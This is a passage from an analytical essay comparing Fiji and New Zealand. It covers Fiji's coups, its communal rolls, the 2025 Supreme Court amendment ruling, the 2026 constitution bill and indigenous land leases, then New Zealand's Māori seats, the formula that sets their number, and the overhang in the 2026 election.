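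Class and region also mattered. Bavadra's Labour Party appealed to indigenous Fijians in the towns and the west, many of whom thought the chiefs should stay out of politics. Cottrell and Ghai write that those who refused to accept the 1987 result included disappointed office-seekers as well as nationalists and worried traditionalists. They also note that chiefs take the largest shares of the rent on communal land, so poor indigenous Fijians resent Indo-Fijian tenants for an inequality that partly begins within their own clans. Poverty studies found that the very poorest people in Fiji were Indo-Fijian. Class and region help explain why an indigenous prime minister with a mixed cabinet seemed such a threat to the old elite, but they explain less well why Indo-Fijian shops and homes were the targets.

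Rivalry among the chiefs was most visible in 2000. Mara, then president, came from the eastern islands, whose chiefs had risen to national leadership under British rule. According to Lal, the rebels openly wanted to restore the primacy of Kubuna, one of Fiji's traditional confederacies of chiefdoms, and Speight demanded Mara's resignation. Mara left office during the crisis. A conflict between Indo-Fijians and indigenous Fijians would not explain why an indigenous president was one of the main targets.

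The army's role is the hardest to explain in ethnic terms. The army has been overwhelmingly indigenous since independence. Indo-Fijians had shown little enthusiasm for fighting for the empire or accepting worse terms than Europeans, and the authorities had been reluctant to recruit them in the Second World War. In 1987 the army's ethnic makeup gave indigenous politicians a veto over who controlled the government, the one thing the constitution left open, although the constitution contained no such veto. Neither community in Cyprus could rely on such a force, because the joint army never formed, and Lebanon's army broke up along sectarian lines when the civil war began.

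In 2000, however, there were soldiers on both sides of the coup, and in 2006 the same indigenous army removed a government that the great majority of indigenous voters had chosen. Its commander had quarrelled with that government over appointments, prosecutions and the mutiny. The 2006 coup is better explained as the army defending its leadership and its independence from civilians than as indigenous Fijians defending their share of power. An army drawn from one community therefore does not reliably protect that community. The 2013 constitution makes the military responsible for the "well-being of Fiji and all Fijians", and some officers have read this as permission to supervise politics.

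The best explanation for all three coups is that an election result or policy threatened powerful people, and at least part of the army was willing to act for them. Most of the popular support for the 1987 and 2000 coups came from ethnic fear, but very little of the support for the 2006 coup did.

### Did communal rolls cause ethnic voting?

Lal argues that the separate rolls did a great deal to sustain ethnic politics. Two-thirds of the seats were on racial rolls, so a party had to consolidate its own community before looking for the other seats it needed to govern, and every issue became an ethnic one.

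Most people voted along ethnic lines. In the first election after independence, 82.6 per cent of indigenous voters supported the Alliance and 74.2 per cent of Indo-Fijians supported the National Federation Party. In 2006 Qarase's party won about 80 per cent of the votes on the indigenous roll, and Labour won a similar share on the Indo-Fijian roll.

But in the same elections, voters supported the same parties in the open seats, which had no communal rolls. In 2006 the two ethnic parties together won all 25 of these seats. This is only partial evidence against Lal, because parties organised to win 46 communal seats were unlikely to change their approach for the other 25. A better comparison is with Guyana and with Trinidad and Tobago, which show that ethnic voting does not require communal rolls. Both also received large numbers of indentured Indian labourers, and neither had communal rolls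 at independence, yet politics in both settled into competition between a mainly Indian party and a mainly African one.

Fiji has had no separate voters' rolls since 2014, so voting before and after the change can be roughly compared. In 2014 Bainimarama's party, FijiFirst, won 59.2 per cent of the vote and 32 of 50 seats. SODELPA, the successor to Qarase's party, won 28.2 per cent of the vote. If indigenous Fijians cast 57 per cent of all votes, in line with the 2007 census, and every SODELPA vote came from them, then at most 49 per cent of indigenous voters supported SODELPA, compared with about 80 per cent for its predecessor in 2006. Most of the rest chose a party that also had strong Indo-Fijian support.

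Bainimarama may have done more to weaken ethnic voting than the end of the separate rolls did. He had governed for nearly eight years with a restricted press, and about 41 per cent of all voters in 2014 chose him personally from the national list. In 2018, SODELPA won 39.9 per cent of the vote under Rabuka, and on the same assumptions the upper limit on its share of the indigenous vote rises to 70 per cent. FijiFirst narrowly kept its majority. Ethnic voting, which had weakened sharply, partly returned even though the electoral system stayed the same.

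In 2022 FijiFirst won 26 of 55 seats. Rabuka's new People's Alliance won 21, the National Federation Party five and SODELPA three, and together they made Rabuka prime minister by 28 votes to 27. Rabuka had once overthrown a government because it depended on Indo-Fijian support, and he now needed the mainly Indo-Fijian National Federation Party for his majority. Such cooperation had been possible under the communal rolls too, as Rabuka and Reddy showed in the 1990s, but under proportional representation their parties would have kept seats in 1999 roughly in line with their votes. The evidence supports a modest version of Lal's claim, in which communal rolls hardened voting habits that also had other sources.

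### The court lowers the bar

Bainimarama's government had made its constitution almost impossible to change. An amendment needed the support of three-quarters of the members of parliament and then of three-quarters of all registered voters. Turnout in the 2022 election was about 68 per cent, and at that level even a unanimous referendum would have failed. Rabuka's coalition tried to loosen the rule in March 2025 but could not win the three-quarters majority it needed in parliament.

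Cabinet then asked the Supreme Court for an opinion. The government argued that the amendment provisions effectively banned amendment and so contradicted the constitution's commitment to democracy. It wanted a two-thirds vote in parliament to be enough. On 29 August 2025 the court held that the 2013 constitution was in force and had replaced that of 1997, even though a military government had imposed it (International IDEA, *Supreme Court ruling lowers constitutional amendment standards*, 2025). But it found a "democratic deficit" in a constitution with such thresholds and gave it only qualified recognition (The Fiji Times, *Court creates pathway for amendments*). It read the amendment rule as requiring the support of two-thirds of all members of parliament and a simple majority of those voting in a referendum.

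The ruling applies to the abolition of communal seats just as it does to the rest of the text. Indigenous voters are now a clear majority, so if united they could in principle approve a return to guaranteed shares even if every Indo-Fijian opposed it. Nobody in government has proposed that. In August 2026, a Constitution Review Commission that had received 1,220 submissions recommended that all seats in the House stay open and that none be reserved for an ethnic group (fijivillage's *CRC recommends 41 seat Parliament and 19 seat Senate* (2026)).

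### The chiefs return through the Senate

The proposed guarantee for the indigenous community is in the Senate, which the commission wanted to revive. It wanted the Great Council of Chiefs, which Rabuka's government has restored, to nominate eight of the 19 senators. The government's bill, introduced on 30 September 2026, would let the chiefs nominate 14 of 23.

| Constitution or proposal | Senators nominated by the chiefs | Share of the Senate |
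|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| 1990 | 24 of 34 | 71% |
| 1997 | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| 2013 | no Senate | – |
| Review commission, 2026 | 8 of 19 | 42% |
| Government bill, 2026 | 14 of 23 | 61% |

A 61 per cent share is close to the indigenous share of the population, but ordinary indigenous voters would have no say in who filled these seats. The Senate would also be fairly weak. It could reject a bill only once and would have to approve it if the House submitted it again, according to Naimatau (2026), in *How the Constitution Bill would reshape Parliament*. The chiefs would have firmer powers over the presidency and their own council. They would appoint the president after consulting the prime minister, and at least nine of their 14 senators would have to approve any change to the council's constitutional role (Rabonu (2026), in *Bill gives Bose Levu Vakaturaga presidential appointment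 power*). The council could thus veto its own abolition, which it could not do under Bainimarama, although a constitutional veto would not have stopped a military ruler in 2012.

The bill keeps 55 seats in the House, with 33 members from constituencies and 22 from party lists. Five constituencies are for small island groups that together have roughly 5 per cent of the population and would elect 15 per cent of the constituency members. Most of their people are indigenous or Rotuman, so this might resemble a communal quota by geography, but the effect on party strength should be small because a party's constituency seats would count towards its proportional share and its list would fill the rest (fijivillage's *Next elections will be held under legal timetable of 2013 Constitution* (2026)). The bill would also allow temporary measures to make party lists more diverse.

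Thirty-eight members voted for the bill at its second reading on 2 October, three more than it needed. Rabuka's coalition partners then turned against it. The National Federation Party objected to the timetable, the Senate and immunity for past coup makers, while SODELPA supported a Senate but wanted the immunity removed. *Constitution vote hangs in balance* (Naimatau, 2026) reports that support could fall to 31 without the partners' seven votes. Chaudhry, who still leads Labour, said the bill was divisive and did not protect minority rights well enough.

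Parliament has set aside 14 to 18 December 2026 to consider the bill, and if it passes, Fiji will hold its first national referendum (Naimatau (2026), in *Parl't approves extra week for Constitution Amendment Bill*). If members reject the bill, it will lapse with this parliament. The president must order the general election by 24 December, and voting must take place by 6 February 2027. The election will use the 2013 system even if the bill passes, because the new constitution would normally take effect only on 31 March 2028.

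## Fiji: land that cannot be sold

Fiji has abolished all the seats it reserved for indigenous Fijians, but indigenous clans still own most of the land. Their share rose from about 83 per cent at independence in 1970 to about 91 per cent now, according to The Fiji Times' *91% of Fiji land iTaukei-owned, 6% is freehold* (iTaukei is the official word for indigenous Fijians). Another 6 per cent is freehold, which its owners may sell, and the state owns the rest. Clans may sell their land only to the state. A public board leases some of it out, and for most of the past century the main farm tenants have been Indo-Fijians growing sugar cane.

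### How the clans became owners

Before British rule, land often passed from one group to another through war, alliances and changes in population. In the 1860s European settlers arrived to grow cotton. Some chiefs sold them land, often to buy guns, and some of that land was not theirs to sell. In *Na ghar ke na ghat ke*, Naidu and Reddy (2002) report that settlers claimed 854,000 acres, almost a fifth of Fiji, but cultivated fewer than 17,000.

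Governor Gordon kept most of the land in indigenous hands after the cession of 1874 because he believed indigenous society would collapse without it. A commission upheld settlers' claims to about 415,000 acres, much of it good coastal land, and an ordinance of 1880 barred the sale of clan land except to the Crown. Even so, a later governor let settlers acquire another 20,000 acres between 1905 and 1909, until Gordon, by then in the House of Lords, objected.

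The ban on sales required a list of owners, so officials mapped the boundaries and registered most of the land to the *mataqali*, a clan of related families. In *Old wine in a new bottle*, Lal and Reddy (2003) attribute this standard unit to the colony's wish for simpler administration and find it much more rigid than the older custom. Registration also fixed the distribution of land among indigenous Fijians. Clans that grew received no more, and some people belong to clans with little or no land. Unclaimed land and the land of extinct clans went to the Crown. Governments began transferring it to the trust board in the 1990s, which accounts for most of the rise in the indigenous share of land since independence.

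Leasing was fairly corrupt at first. Tenants had to approach clan heads one by one and often paid bribes, and some then sublet the land at very high rents. To fix this, Lala Sukuna, a high chief, promoted a single Native Land Trust Board with control over all clan land. Under the *Itaukei Lands Act 1940* (2022), the land belongs to the clan or other group with the customary right to occupy and use it. But the board, now the iTaukei Land Trust Board, decides who may lease the land and has no legal duty to consult the owners. The board also sets aside reserves for indigenous use.

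### Who could change the land laws

The 1970 constitution, whose text is on the legal database PacLII, entrenched the land acts by requiring three-quarters of all members of each house to approve any change. Any three of the chiefs' eight senators could also veto a change to the acts or an attempt to remove that veto.

The constitution also protected tenants by entrenching the law on farm leases in the same way. Changing that law required 39 of the 52 votes in the House of Representatives. The indigenous and general members together had only 30, so they needed at least nine Indo-Fijian votes to weaken the tenants' rights.

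Even the 1990 constitution, which guaranteed an indigenous majority in the House, kept some of this protection. Changes to the land acts now needed only a majority of all members in each house, along with 18 of the chiefs' 24 senators (Reeves, Vakatora and Lal 1996, *The Constitution as Supreme Law*). Changing the lease law still required two-thirds of each house, which in the House meant 47 of 70 votes, and all the indigenous and general members together had 43. The 1997 constitution listed indigenous ownership, freehold ownership and the rights of landlords and tenants among the principles of government (*Fiji Constitution*).

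When Rabuka and later Bainimarama's government discarded these constitutions, the special majorities and the chiefs' veto ended too, but the land acts stayed in force. For years at a time, the right therefore rested on ordinary laws that an unelected government could have repealed by decree. None did, which is more surprising in Bainimarama's case because he abolished both the communal rolls and the Great Council of Chiefs.

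Bainimarama's 2013 constitution replaced the veto with a direct ban on permanent sale. Under the text in Constitute Project's *Fiji 2013* (2013), only the state may acquire clan land, for a public purpose and with compensation, and it must return the land when it no longer needs it. The next clause protects existing leases and requires parliament to secure a fair return for owners and security for tenants. Bainimarama argued that the ban was the first true protection. According to FBC News, he pointed to Momi and Denarau, where private buyers had acquired clan land after it became freehold. Rabuka, whose government had allowed these land swaps, defended them as a lawful way to enable development. If they were lawful, they needed no new legislation, so the chiefs' veto could not have stopped them.

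The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling made these clauses easier to amend too. An amendment now needs the support of 37 of the 55 members of parliament and a majority in a referendum (Narayan (2025), in *Law Society says any change to Constitution requires support*). But most voters are indigenous, so removing the right would require substantial indigenous support.

### The leases run out

Most leases under a 1966 law ran for ten years. Its successor, the Agricultural Landlord and Tenant Act of 1976, gave those tenants a single 20-year extension and set a minimum of 30 years for new leases. With the extension, a ten-year lease signed in 1967 therefore expired in 1997. The act capped annual rent at 6 per cent of the land's unimproved value, which excludes buildings and other work by the tenant. It entitled tenants to compensation for improvements but gave them no right to renew.

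About 73 per cent of Indo-Fijian cane farmers farmed land leased from indigenous owners. In the 1990s Rabuka's party and the National Federation Party tried to negotiate new terms. The trust board wanted to lease under the 1940 act instead, at market rents and for terms as short as five years, while the sugar industry wanted to keep the 30-year minimum. The talks failed, which favoured the owners, because the tenants' members of parliament could block changes to the lease law but could not make owners renew leases.

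Lal and Reddy reproduce the board's figures for cane farms, as they stood in March 2002:

| Year of expiry | Cane leases that expired | Reissued to the same tenant for cane | Share reissued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 72 | 36 | 50% |
| 1998 | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| 1999 | 1,073 | 350 | 33% |
| 2000 | 1,708 | 311 | 18% |
| 2001 | 313 | 141 | 45% |
| **Total** | **3,323** | **883** | **27%** |

In five years, 2,440 tenants lost their cane leases, although the board gave 174 sitting tenants a smaller residential plot. The year of Speight's coup had the most expired leases and the lowest renewal rate. Much of the land went to members of the clans that owned it. The government encouraged them to take up cane farming with grants of F$10,000, but some reportedly took the money and never farmed.

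By May 2004 the board counted 5,500 expired farm leases of all kinds. Indigenous owners had taken over more than 1,900 of the farms, and more than 1,880 had reverted to bush (RNZ 2004). The board's rental income had fallen so far that it recorded an operating loss, and it began inviting former tenants back. Official figures from these years are hard to reconcile. fijivillage's *Landowners Willing To Renew Leases* reports a government count of only 2,252 expiries between 1997 and 2007, with 1,929 of those leases renewed or being renewed.

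Most tenants now keep their farms. The board told fijivillage that it had already renewed 440 of the 602 cane leases ending between 2025 and 2035, and that 32 had gone back to the owners. But about 40 farmers around Seaqaqa and Labasa, in the north, said they had been unable to renew, and one told fijivillage that a renewal typically costs about F$30,000.

### Sugar, eviction and emigration

Naidu and Reddy estimated in 2002 that nearly 3,000 farming families had lost their homes and livelihoods. Some farmers dismantled their houses before their leases ended so the landowners could not occupy them. A farmers' union opened a camp for people with nowhere to go and fed them for almost a year, until its money ran out. The government offered evicted farmers F$28,000 or a new plot, but most received neither.

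The sugar industry lost land and experienced growers at the same time. Expiring leases were probably not the only reason for its decline, since Lal and Reddy also describe worn-out mills and transport, poorer cane and the expected loss of high European prices. Rokobiau's *The Effect of Land Tenure Renewals on Sugar Production in Fiji* finds similar average production trends on all kinds of land, including freehold, where no clan could refuse a renewal. This is only weak evidence about the evictions, because the comparison was mainly meant to check trends before a later policy change.

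The effect of expiring leases on emigration is easy to exaggerate. Horscroft reports in *The Politics of Ethnicity in the Fiji Islands* that emigration doubled after the coups of 1987, a decade before the leases began to expire, and that nearly 90 per cent of the emigrants were Indo-Fijian. The average household in Naidu and Reddy's survey had 6.3 people, so 3,000 displaced families would be about 19,000 people, or between 5 and 6 per cent of Indo-Fijians. Many displaced families moved to towns and squatter settlements. Leaving Fiji took money and relatives abroad, and the average farmer in the survey had eight years of schooling.

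Some families may have left earlier because they expected to lose their farms. *Politics and Society in Post-Coup Fiji*, an article published by Cultural Survival, reported that a few years after the 1987 coups, about 21,000 Indo-Fijian cane growers were already worried about their leases expiring. The land right therefore probably shifted the population in the owners' favour, but the coups shifted it more.

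### The owners' case

Owners complain most about how little they receive. In 2003 the board kept 25 per cent of the rent and the heads of the landowning groups took 22.5 per cent. The rest went to ordinary members, who might number more than a thousand. Lal and Reddy put the average rent on cane land at F$92 a hectare, of which members shared about F$44. One member might receive F$2 and another, in a small clan with good land, F$3,879. Maika Qarikau, who ran the board, described a landowner who got F$250 from a farm that grossed F$10,000, lost more than half of that F$250 to deductions and was left with "peanuts".

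The economists John Davies and Courtney Gallimore made the fullest case against the 1976 act. In Maori News' *The Land Rent Debate* (2000), they calculated that cane tenants paid an average of F$66 a hectare, or 2.4 per cent of what the land could produce. The cane growers' association had defended the formula by citing rents of F$150 to F$480. Davies and Gallimore replied that these were legal maximums which few tenants paid. They said that charging the maximums would have brought owners another F$27 million a year. Davies concluded, according to Pasifik Nius, that the end of Indian indenture had merely shifted indenture on to the landowners.

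Their estimate of a F$27 million annual shortfall depends on a claim that 40 per cent of cane leases were on first-class land. Lal and Reddy put the share of first-class land below 1 per cent. If the formula yields F$92 on land of that quality, the annual shortfall on the same 103,474 hectares was about F$2.7 million, a tenth as much. Many tenants also paid "goodwill" money to get a lease. Lal and Reddy estimate that rent and goodwill together came to 10 to 14 per cent of gross output, close to rents in Queensland and Britain.

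Higher rents would not have resolved every complaint. Many owners wanted to farm for themselves, and the board had often leased out their best land without asking them. They also resented getting no direct share of the high prices Europe paid for Fijian sugar, though those prices had raised land values and therefore rents.

The board has since cut its deductions to 18 per cent, including 10 per cent for an indigenous wealth fund (Fijian Government's *Empowering iTaukei Landowners* (2024)). It distributes about F$120 million a year to owners, according to FBC News' *55,000 TLTB leases, $120m distributed* (2026), and most of its leases are now residential. Cane rents remain fixed at 6 per cent of unimproved value, but a parliamentary committee wants a review of the law (Fiji Sun's *Over 1,000 sugarcane leases to expire by 2030*).

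### The tenants' case

Tenants answer that their profits were small and that they bore the risk. Lal and Reddy estimate that 92 per cent of growers made about F$2,000 a year per household from cane after costs. Families had cleared and improved the same farms for generations, and most of those evicted never received the compensation provided for in the act. A short lease also gives a farmer little reason to invest and is no use as security for a loan.

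Few Indo-Fijians could buy land instead of leasing it. They owned about 1.7 per cent of Fiji's land as freehold when they made up more than 40 per cent of the population. Naidu and Reddy surveyed 354 cane farmers, nearly all of them Indo-Fijian, and 97 per cent of those who answered wanted any new lease to come under the 1976 act. Only 3 per cent would have chosen resettlement over renewal or a cash payment. Some farmers compared the cycle of leasing, improving and losing a farm to their ancestors' indenture, as Davies had done on behalf of the owners.

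Landowners and tenants had more interests in common than either side usually admitted. Davies and Gallimore argued that low rents also put tenants at risk, because an owner who earns almost nothing from a lease loses little by ending it (Scoop's *Reforming The Use Of Agricultural Land In Fiji*). The board's losses after the evictions showed that owners needed tenants too.

### Why the land right outlasted the seats

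Indigenous Fijians kept all their reserved seats in 1987 and 1999 but still lost control of the government. Their land rights did not depend on who governed. The board collected rent under Bavadra and Chaudhry as it had under Mara, so owners could benefit without a majority or a coalition partner.

Unlike a seat, land can also be shared by two communities, since one can own a field while the other makes a living from it. This gave Indo-Fijians a reason to accept indigenous ownership, at least while the leases lasted. The tenants did not ask for the right to buy. Their main demands, as Naidu and Reddy list them, were longer leases, reasonable rents, proper notice and fair compensation.

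Indigenous parties that disagreed about chiefs, coups and voting rules all supported clan ownership. Most soldiers presumably did too, since they came overwhelmingly from the landowning community. Any ruler who abolished clan ownership would have been taking property from soldiers' families, who lost much less when the communal seats ended.

Indigenous Fijians still feared losing their land even though their ownership was secure. Politicians kept using that fear to win their votes, even while the chiefs' nominees could veto any hostile law. The indigenous population almost doubled between 1966 and 1996, so the clans' 3.7 million acres went from about 18 acres per person to about nine. Unlike a fixed share of seats, which gives a community the same voting power as it grows, a fixed area of land has to support more people.

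Property is not always safer than seats. The tenants' leases were also property, and an entrenched law protected them. But that law let each lease end on a fixed date, and the tenants had no army and, by 1997, did not make up the larger share of the population.

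## New Zealand: the Māori seats, from a fixed four to a formula

Māori have had their own seats in New Zealand's parliament since 1867, though an ordinary majority of members could have abolished them at any time. Unlike indigenous Fijians, Māori became a small minority within a generation of colonisation, and they had neither an army nor a veto to protect the seats. The number of seats stayed at four for 129 years. Since 1996 a formula has set the number, based partly on how many Māori choose to vote on a separate roll.

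### Four seats for 60,000 people

Britain signed the Treaty of Waitangi with about 540 Māori chiefs in 1840, and an act of 1852 gave the colony an elected parliament. According to *‘A Proud Thing To Have Recorded’* (Moon 2013), New Zealand had about 56,400 Māori and 31,272 Europeans in 1853, which made Māori 64 per cent of the population. Only men with property worth at least £50 could vote, and most Māori land belonged to communities rather than individuals, so only about 300 of the 5,849 enrolled voters were Māori.

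Immigration soon turned Māori from a majority into a minority, and in the 1860s the government fought a series of wars with Māori communities over land and authority. The Maori Representation Act of 1867 created four seats and let almost all Māori men aged 21 and over vote for them, with no property test. European men gained the same right in 1879. Moon finds that some legislators hoped to pacify Māori, while others thought the House should represent them. The act was a temporary measure that its supporters expected to last about five years, until Māori held individual titles to their land and could qualify for the ordinary roll (The Spinoff's *The Māori seats explained*).

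*Māori Representation in a Shrunken Parliament* (Christoffel, 2018) attributes the choice of four seats to rivalry between New Zealand's two main islands. Population had little to do with it. The South Island, where few Māori lived, was to have one Māori seat, and South Island members argued that more than three in the North Island would upset the balance between the islands. As a result, four members represented about 60,000 Māori, while 72 represented about 250,000 settlers. The Māori representation ratio, their share of seats divided by their share of the population, was 0.27.

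| Year | Māori per Māori seat | People per European or general seat | First figure as a multiple of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1867 | 15,000 | 3,470 | 4.32 |
| 1887 | 10,492 | 6,630 | 1.58 |
| 1890 | 10,468 | 8,952 | 1.17 |
| 2025 | 74,367 | 70,037 | 1.06 |

The 2025 row counts only the Māori population that the formula assigns to the Māori roll, and compares it with general seats in the South Island.

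### How four seats came to be a fair share

Māori objected to the number of seats almost at once. In 1876 they petitioned parliament, with 395 signatures, to make the seats permanent and to give Māori as many members, relative to their numbers, as Europeans had. Parliament made the seats permanent that year but did not add any. In 1885 John Ballance, the minister for Māori affairs, promised Māori audiences that he would propose proportional representation for them. A year later he told another meeting that parliament would not agree to more Māori members.

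The shortfall narrowed because parliament cut the number of European seats to save money. By 1887 the colony was deep in debt, and the premier, Harry Atkinson, introduced a bill to cut both the European and the Māori seats by about a quarter. Tame Parata, whose South Island seat would have been abolished, said his people would lose their advocate after all the injustices they had suffered. Atkinson gave way, and parliament reduced the European seats from 91 to 70 but kept all four Māori ones. Opponents accused the Māori members of selling their votes for this concession, which the members denied.

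The Māori population was falling at the time, while the European population grew and parliament kept the number of European seats at 76 from 1902 until 1969. On the available figures, which rest on rather unreliable counts of Māori, the gap had closed by 1896. Between 1908 and 1931 a European seat represented more people than a Māori seat, by up to 18 per cent. For about half a century Māori had roughly the share they had asked for, and Christoffel uses these figures to correct several historians who wrote that Māori were always under-represented before the 1990s.

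The four seats gave Māori about a quarter of their proportional share in 1867 and nearly all of it by 1900, because the populations and the number of other seats had changed. Parliament had not planned this, apart from deciding in 1887 to keep the fourth seat.

### The guarantee becomes a ceiling

The four seats could limit Māori representation because the law largely prevented Māori from winning any others. An act of 1893 barred most Māori from voting or standing in European seats, and from 1896 only people of mixed descent, whom the law called "half-castes", could choose between Māori and European seats. James Carroll, who had a European father, held European seats from 1893 to 1919, so for 26 years parliament had five Māori members. Carroll wanted to abolish the Māori seats and put everyone on one roll. Most other Māori members disagreed. Hone Heke, who represented the far north, argued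 in 1902 that Māori interests often differed entirely from European ones.

After Carroll's defeat, no Māori candidate won a European seat until 1975. Māori voters did not get the secret ballot until 1937, 67 years after Europeans, and parliament did not set up rolls for them until 1949.

By 1943 the Māori population was growing fast and the gap had reopened. A 1965 law required an independent Representation Commission to recalculate the number of European seats in the North Island after each census, but left the Māori seats at four. Over the next three decades the other seats, by then called general seats, rose from 76 to 95. The Māori scholar Ranginui Walker, whom Christoffel quotes, complained in 1990 that the country gained a general seat for each additional 30,000 people, while 404,778 Māori still had four. At one seat per 30,000 people, Māori would have had 13.

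Walker's comparison overstates the loss, because Māori had been free to vote on the general roll since 1975, and many did. But those who wanted to vote as Māori had only four seats, however many people joined the Māori roll.

Parliament had already tied the number of Māori seats to enrolment in 1975, under a Labour government, but a National government repealed the rule in 1976 before it had been used. Labour, the main party of the left, held all four seats at the time, and National, its rival on the right, could expect Labour to win any new ones.

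### The advice to abolish them

In 1986 the Royal Commission on the Electoral System recommended that New Zealand adopt mixed-member proportional representation (MMP). Under MMP, each voter has two votes, one for a local member and one for a party. The party vote decides how many of the 120 seats each party should have. If a party wins fewer local seats than that, members from its list fill the rest.

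The commission concluded that the Māori seats would no longer be necessary under MMP. The votes of most Māori were confined to four safe seats, so politicians elsewhere could ignore them. Under MMP a party vote counts the same wherever the voter lives, so every party has a reason to seek Māori support. The commission also proposed letting parties that mainly represented Māori win list seats without reaching the usual minimum share of the vote.

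The legal scholar Carwyn Jones points out, in *The Māori seats aren’t the problem with MMP* (2026), that the commission credited a separate roll with providing representation "by Maori who are democratically accountable to Maori electors". But it judged that a common roll would have greater advantages.

Māori organisations campaigned to keep the seats. They had complained that four were too few, and the commission was proposing none. A party ranks the candidates on its list, so it can drop a Māori member who opposes it, whereas only Māori voters can remove the member for a Māori seat. Many Māori also saw the seats as recognition of the treaty and thought parliament should not remove them without Māori consent. The commission itself had said that Māori and the Crown needed to settle the constitutional position of Māori together.

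In the Electoral Act of 1993, Parliament kept the Māori seats but replaced the fixed number of four with a formula. Voters approved MMP in a referendum that year. The first MMP election, in 1996, had five Māori seats, and there have been seven since 2002. Māori voters seem satisfied with the combination of MMP and the seats. When New Zealand held another referendum on MMP in 2011, between 79 and 86 per cent of voters in each Māori seat wanted to keep it, compared with 58 per cent nationally.

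### How the formula works

The calculation begins with everyone of Māori descent, including children. Officials divide this population between the two rolls in the same proportion as the Māori adults who have enrolled. If D is the number of people of Māori descent, M the number of voters on the Māori roll and G the number of Māori voters on the general roll, then

Māori electoral population = D × M / (M + G).

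They then divide the result by the South Island quota, which is the average population of the South Island's 16 general seats, and round to the nearest whole number. The law fixes the number of those seats at 16 to protect the less populated island, so their average population sets the standard size for seats in the rest of the country.

The Spinoff's *How many Māori seats should there be in parliament?* (2026) gives the figures from the 2025 boundary review. The South Island quota was 70,037 people, and the seven Māori seats averaged 74,367 people each. The total Māori electoral population was therefore about 520,600, or 7.43 quotas, which rounds down to seven seats. An eighth seat required more than 7.5 quotas, or about 525,300 people, so the population was about 4,700 short.

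Rounding explains why the Māori seats are now 6 per cent larger than the South Island ones. If the Māori electoral population had been 4,700 larger, there would have been eight Māori seats averaging about 65,700 people, and the general seats would have been larger. This imbalance is much smaller than the one in 1867, and the side it favours can change from one review to the next.

The choice of roll affects the number more than one might expect. In April 2026, according to The Spinoff, the Māori roll had more than 305,000 voters and the general roll more than 257,000 Māori voters, with over a million people of Māori descent in all. On those rounded figures:

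- A voter who moves from the general roll to the Māori roll adds about 1.8 people to the Māori electoral population, because a share of the children and unenrolled adults moves too.
- A Māori adult who enrols for the first time on the Māori roll adds about 0.8.
- One who enrols for the first time on the general roll subtracts about 1.0, by lowering the Māori roll's share of the total.

At that rate, about 2,600 people switching rolls would have added an eighth seat in 2025. Campaigns to persuade Māori to change rolls can therefore matter as much as births.

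The April figures also support the claim by Te Pāti Māori, the Māori Party, that eight seats are already due. They give a Māori electoral population of about 543,000, which is 7.75 times the South Island quota used in the review. That would round to eight seats unless the quota had grown by more than about 3 per cent since then.

In November, Taonui (2026) reported in *Latest data Māori roll defeats Paul Goldsmith’s electoral restrictions* that the Māori roll had reached another record, with three voters moving to it for every one who left. Enrolment had risen even though a new law closed the rolls 13 days before the election.

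If every Māori voter chose the Māori roll, a million people divided by the 2025 quota would give 14 seats. The Spinoff has published estimates of 13 or 14 and of about 16. The actual number would probably be above 14, because Māori leaving the general roll in the South Island would also shrink the quota. If hardly anyone chose the Māori roll, there would be hardly any seats. Unlike a quota recalculated only from a census, this formula reflects how many members of a community want separate representation as well as how many members there are.

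That measure is imperfect. Supporters of the seats say officials put many Māori on the general roll by default, so some of those 257,000 may never have chosen it.

### The bill to postpone the next review

The formula changes the number of Māori seats only when electoral boundaries are reviewed. Reviews have followed each five-yearly census, which New Zealand is replacing with annual figures drawn mostly from records the government already holds. New Zealand Parliament's *Electoral (District Boundaries) Amendment Bill* (2026), which the government introduced on 2 March, would take effect in 2030 and require a review during every second parliament. The first review would set the boundaries for the election due in 2032, so the number of Māori seats would stay at seven until then.

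Rawiri Waititi, co-leader of Te Pāti Māori, called this "completely undemocratic" and said Māori would have the numbers for nine or ten seats by 2032. The New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties wanted the Māori seats adjusted before every election.

The bill might have delayed an eighth seat by less than these critics suggest. The last review used the 2023 census and finished in 2025. On the same timetable, a review based on a 2028 census would have finished in 2030, also too late for the 2029 election. Critics have a stronger argument when they say that annual figures would allow more frequent reviews, whereas the government proposed slightly less frequent ones.

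The rules for dividing the country into general seats are entrenched, so changing them takes three-quarters of all members of parliament or a majority in a referendum. The bill puts the matching rules for Māori seats in a separate part, among the provisions that an ordinary majority in parliament can change.

The bill probably lapsed. In August the New Zealand Parliament still listed it as awaiting its second reading. The broadcaster RNZ counted more than 60 unfinished bills when the House rose on 23 September, according to News Wire's *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished* (2026). That report is AI-written and does not name this bill. A new parliament can revive lapsed bills, so the postponement may return.

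### The election of November 2026

New Zealand's election on 7 November 2026 ended in a tie. The governing coalition of National and two smaller parties, ACT and New Zealand First, won 65 of the 130 seats (MacManus (2026), in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*). Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori won 58, and Opportunity, a centrist party new to parliament, won the other seven.

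Parliament normally has 120 seats. The ten extra are overhang seats, which arise when a party wins more local seats than its share of the party vote entitles it to. The party keeps every seat it won, so parliament grows. Te Pāti Māori won five of the seven Māori seats, but its party vote entitled it to only one, so four were overhang. It had asked its supporters for their local votes and encouraged them to give their party votes to other left-wing parties. National won 40 local seats, but its 28.35 per cent of the party vote entitled it to 34, so six were overhang.

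The table removes the overhang seats while leaving everyone's votes as they were.

| | Final result | Without Te Pāti Māori's four | Without National's six | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National, ACT, New Zealand First | 65 | 65 | 59 | 59 |
| Labour, Greens, Te Pāti Māori | 58 | 54 | 58 | 54 |
| Opportunity | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 130 | 126 | 124 | 120 |
| Needed for a majority | 66 | 64 | 63 | 61 |

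The coalition could have governed alone if Te Pāti Māori had won no overhang seats. The left could have governed with Opportunity's support if National had won none, or if there had been no overhang at all. These calculations hold the votes fixed, though voters and parties would probably have behaved differently under other rules. They still help explain why overhang, a technical feature of MMP that had rarely added more than a seat or two, suddenly became a reason to argue about the Māori seats.

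### The proposal for a referendum

David Seymour, who leads ACT, said in late November that the party might ask its coalition partners for a binding referendum on abolishing the seats. The referendum could take place in November 2027 and settle the rules for the 2029 election. Seymour conceded that MMP would still have an underlying problem, but called the Māori seats "the proximal cause of the current overhang" (Oliver (2026), in *David Seymour wants a Māori seats referendum*). He argued that Māori would still have the vote and that they already win other seats.

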